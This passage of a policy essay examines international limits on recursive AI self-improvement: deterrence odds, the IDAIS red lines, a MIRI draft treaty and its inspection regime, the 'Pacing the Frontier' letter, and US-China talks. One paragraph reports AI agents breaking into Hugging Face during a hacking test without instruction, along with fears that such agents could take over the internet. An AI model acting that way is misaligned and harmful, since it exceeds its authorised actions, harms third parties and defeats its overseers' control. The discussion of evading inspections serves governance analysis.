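In December 2025 Delaney estimated the odds of the prediction coming true, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would respond with sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

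These figures are one researcher's judgements, and their structure probably undercounts success. Deterrence works best when nobody has to carry out the threat, but Delaney's second step requires attacks that cause a real delay. If the United States held back because it expected attacks, the step would fail by his definition even though MAIM had worked. He does say that the expectation of sabotage could affect whether the United States races at all, but his total includes no separate figure for this.

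Delaney does not think the odds are enough to decide whether MAIM is desirable. Someone who believes control is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept a greater risk of war to get one, while someone who thinks control is fairly easy, or who fears nuclear war more, may prefer to let the leader go ahead.

Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr calls for greater resilience, and for mutual restraint and assurances in place of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise building resilience into the AI ecosystem. They think states are racing partly because they expect whichever comes first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

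A state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack first or to rush. But resilience is in tension with MAIM, which depends on projects staying easy to disrupt. If the United States made its data centres much harder to disable, China might interpret this as preparation to survive a crisis or to start a recursion that nobody could stop.

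## The argument as a case for limits between states

A year before Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed threats of sabotage, a group of Chinese and Western scientists tried to agree on limits for AI. They met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), and a few of them had worked for governments. They were serious about international limits, whereas Good had been half joking in 1962 when he suggested that the United Nations should control the first very intelligent machine.

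According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed the resulting statement, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao). Other signatories were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, and some British officials. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* also mentions the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The statement showed that people close to Chinese policy could accept the first steps of the recursion argument as a reason for limits, though it did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

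The first of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so the rule covers automated researchers designing a successor as well as a program that rewrites itself.

The word "assistance" makes the rule stricter, because a company that approved a fully automated laboratory and then left it alone would break it. But the signatories did not specify how much assistance is enough, so a laboratory that kept one engineer involved might comply while running almost as fast as a fully automated one. The rule also forbids an ability, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja later wanted to deter an activity. Testers can look for an ability before anyone uses it, but a developer may not know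 that a model has it until training ends.

The signatories worried about misuse and about people losing control of AI. They did not discuss one country using it to dominate the others, which is the main reason a government might cheat on agreed limits. The omission probably made the statement easier to sign, because neither side had to describe the other as the danger.

For enforcement, they wanted governments to register large training runs and to let companies sell in world markets only if their home country's rules passed an international audit. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, proposed an international body that could also set standards for verification. Losing access to markets would not deter a secret military laboratory with nothing to sell,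 though it would hurt a company with customers abroad.

### A treaty against research

Computing power is the easiest thing to limit, because inspectors can count chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed such a limit in a draft treaty that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. But a fixed cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can build more capable systems with the same computing power.

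In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team therefore proposed limits on research as well. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, one chip could do what 16 did at the start. Progress can also come in jumps, and by the same estimate the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary improvement.

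Their draft would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so companies could not train another model like it, though they could keep running it. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

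The draft would also restrict several kinds of research:

- better training methods, if they would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- ways of spreading training across many sites, which could help a project avoid inspectors;
- more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture them.

Member states could not fund, publish or teach prohibited work in these fields. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

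Scher and colleagues point out that since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because governments controlled most early nuclear research, whereas thousands of people in private companies already know how to train advanced AI.

The draft agreement would stay in force until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies the sacrifice. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that a few years would be enough to make AI safe, has much less reason to accept a ban on research.

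### What inspectors could see

Critics of deterrence had already objected that developing a better algorithm leaves little visible evidence. This is an equally serious problem for a treaty, because a state that suspects its rival of secret research has a reason to start its own.

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring AI researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers could receive money and asylum. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet nuclear scientists.

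Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. This second check is useful because a secret discovery does little for a state until somebody trains a model with it. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might pursue a completely different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Interviews and inspections would work best against a large project using current methods.

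Another weakness in the draft's procedure for surprise inspections is that the coalition's executive council must approve each one by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratory. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed removing this kind of veto, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The other side would still learn something from a refusal, but not whether the refusing state was hiding a forbidden project or only military secrets.

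Automated research makes interviews less useful because the researchers are no longer people. It makes chips more important, but inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they considered this difficulty manageable because existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance AI research substantially. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development. An agreement signed now would have to cover the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to require more intrusive inspections.

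The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would still restrict a secret automated laboratory. Aschenbrenner estimated that an A100, an older Nvidia chip, could produce about 33,000 tokens an hour. Chan and colleagues equate about 500,000 tokens with a day's work by one researcher. On those figures, 16 A100s could match about 25 researchers, and 16 H100s perhaps two or three times as many, but no chips would be left for experiments. A state could hide many such groups of chips, but each would add to the risk of discovery. So an agreement might not stop secret research completely, but it could keep it far smaller than an open laboratory's.

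### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web covered it under the headline *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. According to Notebookcheck, they included Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter as companies.

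As Fortune (2026) reported, they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development". Many of the people doing automated research were now asking for a way to slow it down. The commission that called for a Manhattan Project had never mentioned such research.

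The signers did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supported their request and took the letter mainly as evidence that people in these companies expected automated research to accelerate soon and were afraid of it. Signing was also easy, since it did not oblige any company to give up revenue or computing time.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no lab could risk slowing down alone. If the signatories meant what they wrote, they are closer to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, in which each lab would hold back if it could be sure the others would too. Inspections help much more in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma.

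The US government could already keep AI models from customers. Fortune reports that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own. But a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. Restrictions on release might therefore not stop a company from using its models to build better ones, and might even free more chips for that work.

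### Seventeen months or three years

In September, Chan and colleagues gave governments a rough estimate that recursive self-improvement could make AI progress ten times faster in about a year and a half, given full automation and no shortage of computing power or data. The co-authors included Hinton and Bengio, who had both signed the Beijing statement, as well as Pachocki and Clark.

They started with the current pace of software improvement, which doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. They averaged estimates from three fields of AI research to set λ, the returns to adding researchers, at 1.40 and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, at 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so after nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

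A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, despite any duplicated work. If λ is 0.6 and r, the ratio of the two numbers, stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years. The estimates of r are also uncertain, and for two of the three fields the 90% range extends below 1, where progress would slow down instead. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the models are simplified and might not apply to an enormous number of researchers.

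The difference between 17 months and three years matters a great deal to diplomats, but even three years is short for negotiating a treaty and training inspectors. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare before they know whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve. Governments could limit how much capabilities rise in a given period, and develop ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre without shutting down the rest.

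They recommend that states share information about incidents, agree on early warning signs and pay for research on verification. They also want governments to clarify whether they would deter a rival from expanding automated research. These recommendations are compatible with both MAIM and a treaty. They are much more cautious than the MIRI draft, which would stop most of this research before anyone had settled the question about returns.

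Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse such powers, for instance by slowing every company except a favoured one. Similarly, a state that helps design an inspection system might write rules that burden its rival's laboratories more than its own, and the rival would check every clause for this.

### Amodei changes course

In 2024 and early 2025, Amodei argued that democracies should seek a lead in AI and might be able to make that lead last. In May 2026, Anthropic still argued that tighter chip controls would preserve America's advantage and make it easier to engage China on safety. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for binding audits of advanced models, but according to The Decoder, it also presented AI as a strategic weapon.

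By September, Amodei had changed his mind about speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought full recursive self-improvement might outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

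His second reason was an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had told them to attack it. Amodei feared that a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. The incident supports better containment more than it supports the recursion argument, because the agents did not improve themselves. But it suggests that a company might be unable to keep a much larger population of automated researchers within its instructions.

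Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023. He thought that studying the weak models of that time to make powerful AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he believed that researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic promised to do so, and he wanted governments to require it of the others. He also asked democratic governments to help companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. He wanted those governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian states too, while taking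 seriously the problem of checking that they complied.

Amodei wrote that companies could gain the time they needed without sacrificing America's lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still wanted restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with stronger protection against model theft. His conclusion about the pace of AI was new, but he still thought democracies had to stay ahead.

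A general slowdown might also help Amodei's company, Anthropic, stay ahead of its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. This objection is weaker against the outside evaluators than against limits that the leading companies might negotiate among themselves.

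### Washington and Beijing

The two governments acted quickly after that, but they did not move towards limits on research. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Axios and Reuters, the United States said both sides had agreed to this name. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, although Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

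The American name at least refers to the possible result of recursive self-improvement, whereas the Chinese one could cover anything from deepfakes to military drones. Neither name refers to automated research, which the July letter had identified as the activity to control. The terms reported in the press included no limit on such research.

An incident channel could help if a group of agents like those in July attacked a company in the other country. It would help much less with a laboratory whose automated researchers were working as intended, because the laboratory would have no accident to report, even though that case might be the most dangerous for its rivals. For the channel to cover it, the two governments would have to agree to report something like the early warning signs that Chan and colleagues recommend.

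On 29 September, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", no court could enforce it. It is between the US government and American companies, so it gives China no right to check anything. It might still help a later treaty, because auditors who know how an American laboratory works could show foreign inspectors what to look for.

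Chinese commentators had reasons to distrust the new American interest in restraint. The state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A study published by Fudan University in Shanghai examined his June essay for commercial interests and political considerations, and considered whether later American regulation had exposed a gap between AI companies' claims about safety and their concrete interests.

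The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei was inviting China to discuss a slowdown while asking Washington to deny it chips, and his company had argued that talks would go better once America's lead was secure. To a Chinese official, this could look like an offer to slow down while China was still behind. The Beijing statement had avoided this problem by applying the same red line to everyone. Some of its signatories were Chinese, which shows that the objection in Global Times was to Amodei's terms at least as much as to the idea of limits.

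### Handing over the lead

According to Alberto, Trump replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". The day after the announcement about talks with China, he also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported. His first remark condenses steps 4 and 5 of the recursion argument, and does not distinguish between building the most powerful AI first and being able to control it.

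According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied instead that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. That example shows that one company can hold back a product, but not that a company would stop using its best systems for research while its competitors carried on.

Trump's worry is reasonable if only one side slows down. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If American companies instead halved their pace and Chinese companies did not, the two would draw level after a year. The Americans would by then have made the progress they could have made in six months at full speed, so they would again have gained only six months. A leader that slows down alone cannot gain more time than the length of its lead,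 so a six-month lead would not provide the year or two that Amodei wanted.

The leader could lose much more if the follower automated its research while the leader was holding back. In the six-month example at the start, the first project to automate gained a lead of five years' ordinary progress, and the follower could gain a similar lead here. An unverified promise of restraint would therefore not satisfy anyone who believes step 4.

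The objection that a state would hand over its lead by accepting limits is weaker if both sides can check the agreement, unless the other side could hide a large automated laboratory. Inspectors would need to find only a project big enough to pull ahead before the other side could respond, not every new idea. Whether they could do that depends on how much computing power such a project needs, and the evidence on this is mixed.

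In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead outlined American legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He welcomed the incident channel with China and reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

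A speed limit is more precise than the Beijing red line if regulators can measure the speed. It could cover a laboratory in which people still did a little of the work, while the word "full" in the red line might exempt it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and was encouraging others to race too. He also thought the example was woefully inadequate.

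American legislation would not bind Chinese companies, so the arithmetic of the six-month lead would still apply. Amodei supports chip controls as a way to slow those companies without their consent. Chinese progress may also slow without any negotiation. If Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American models, they will have less to learn when American progress slows. Amodei also wants to stop them from training their models on the outputs of American models, which would protect the lead but make Chinese progress depend less on the American pace.
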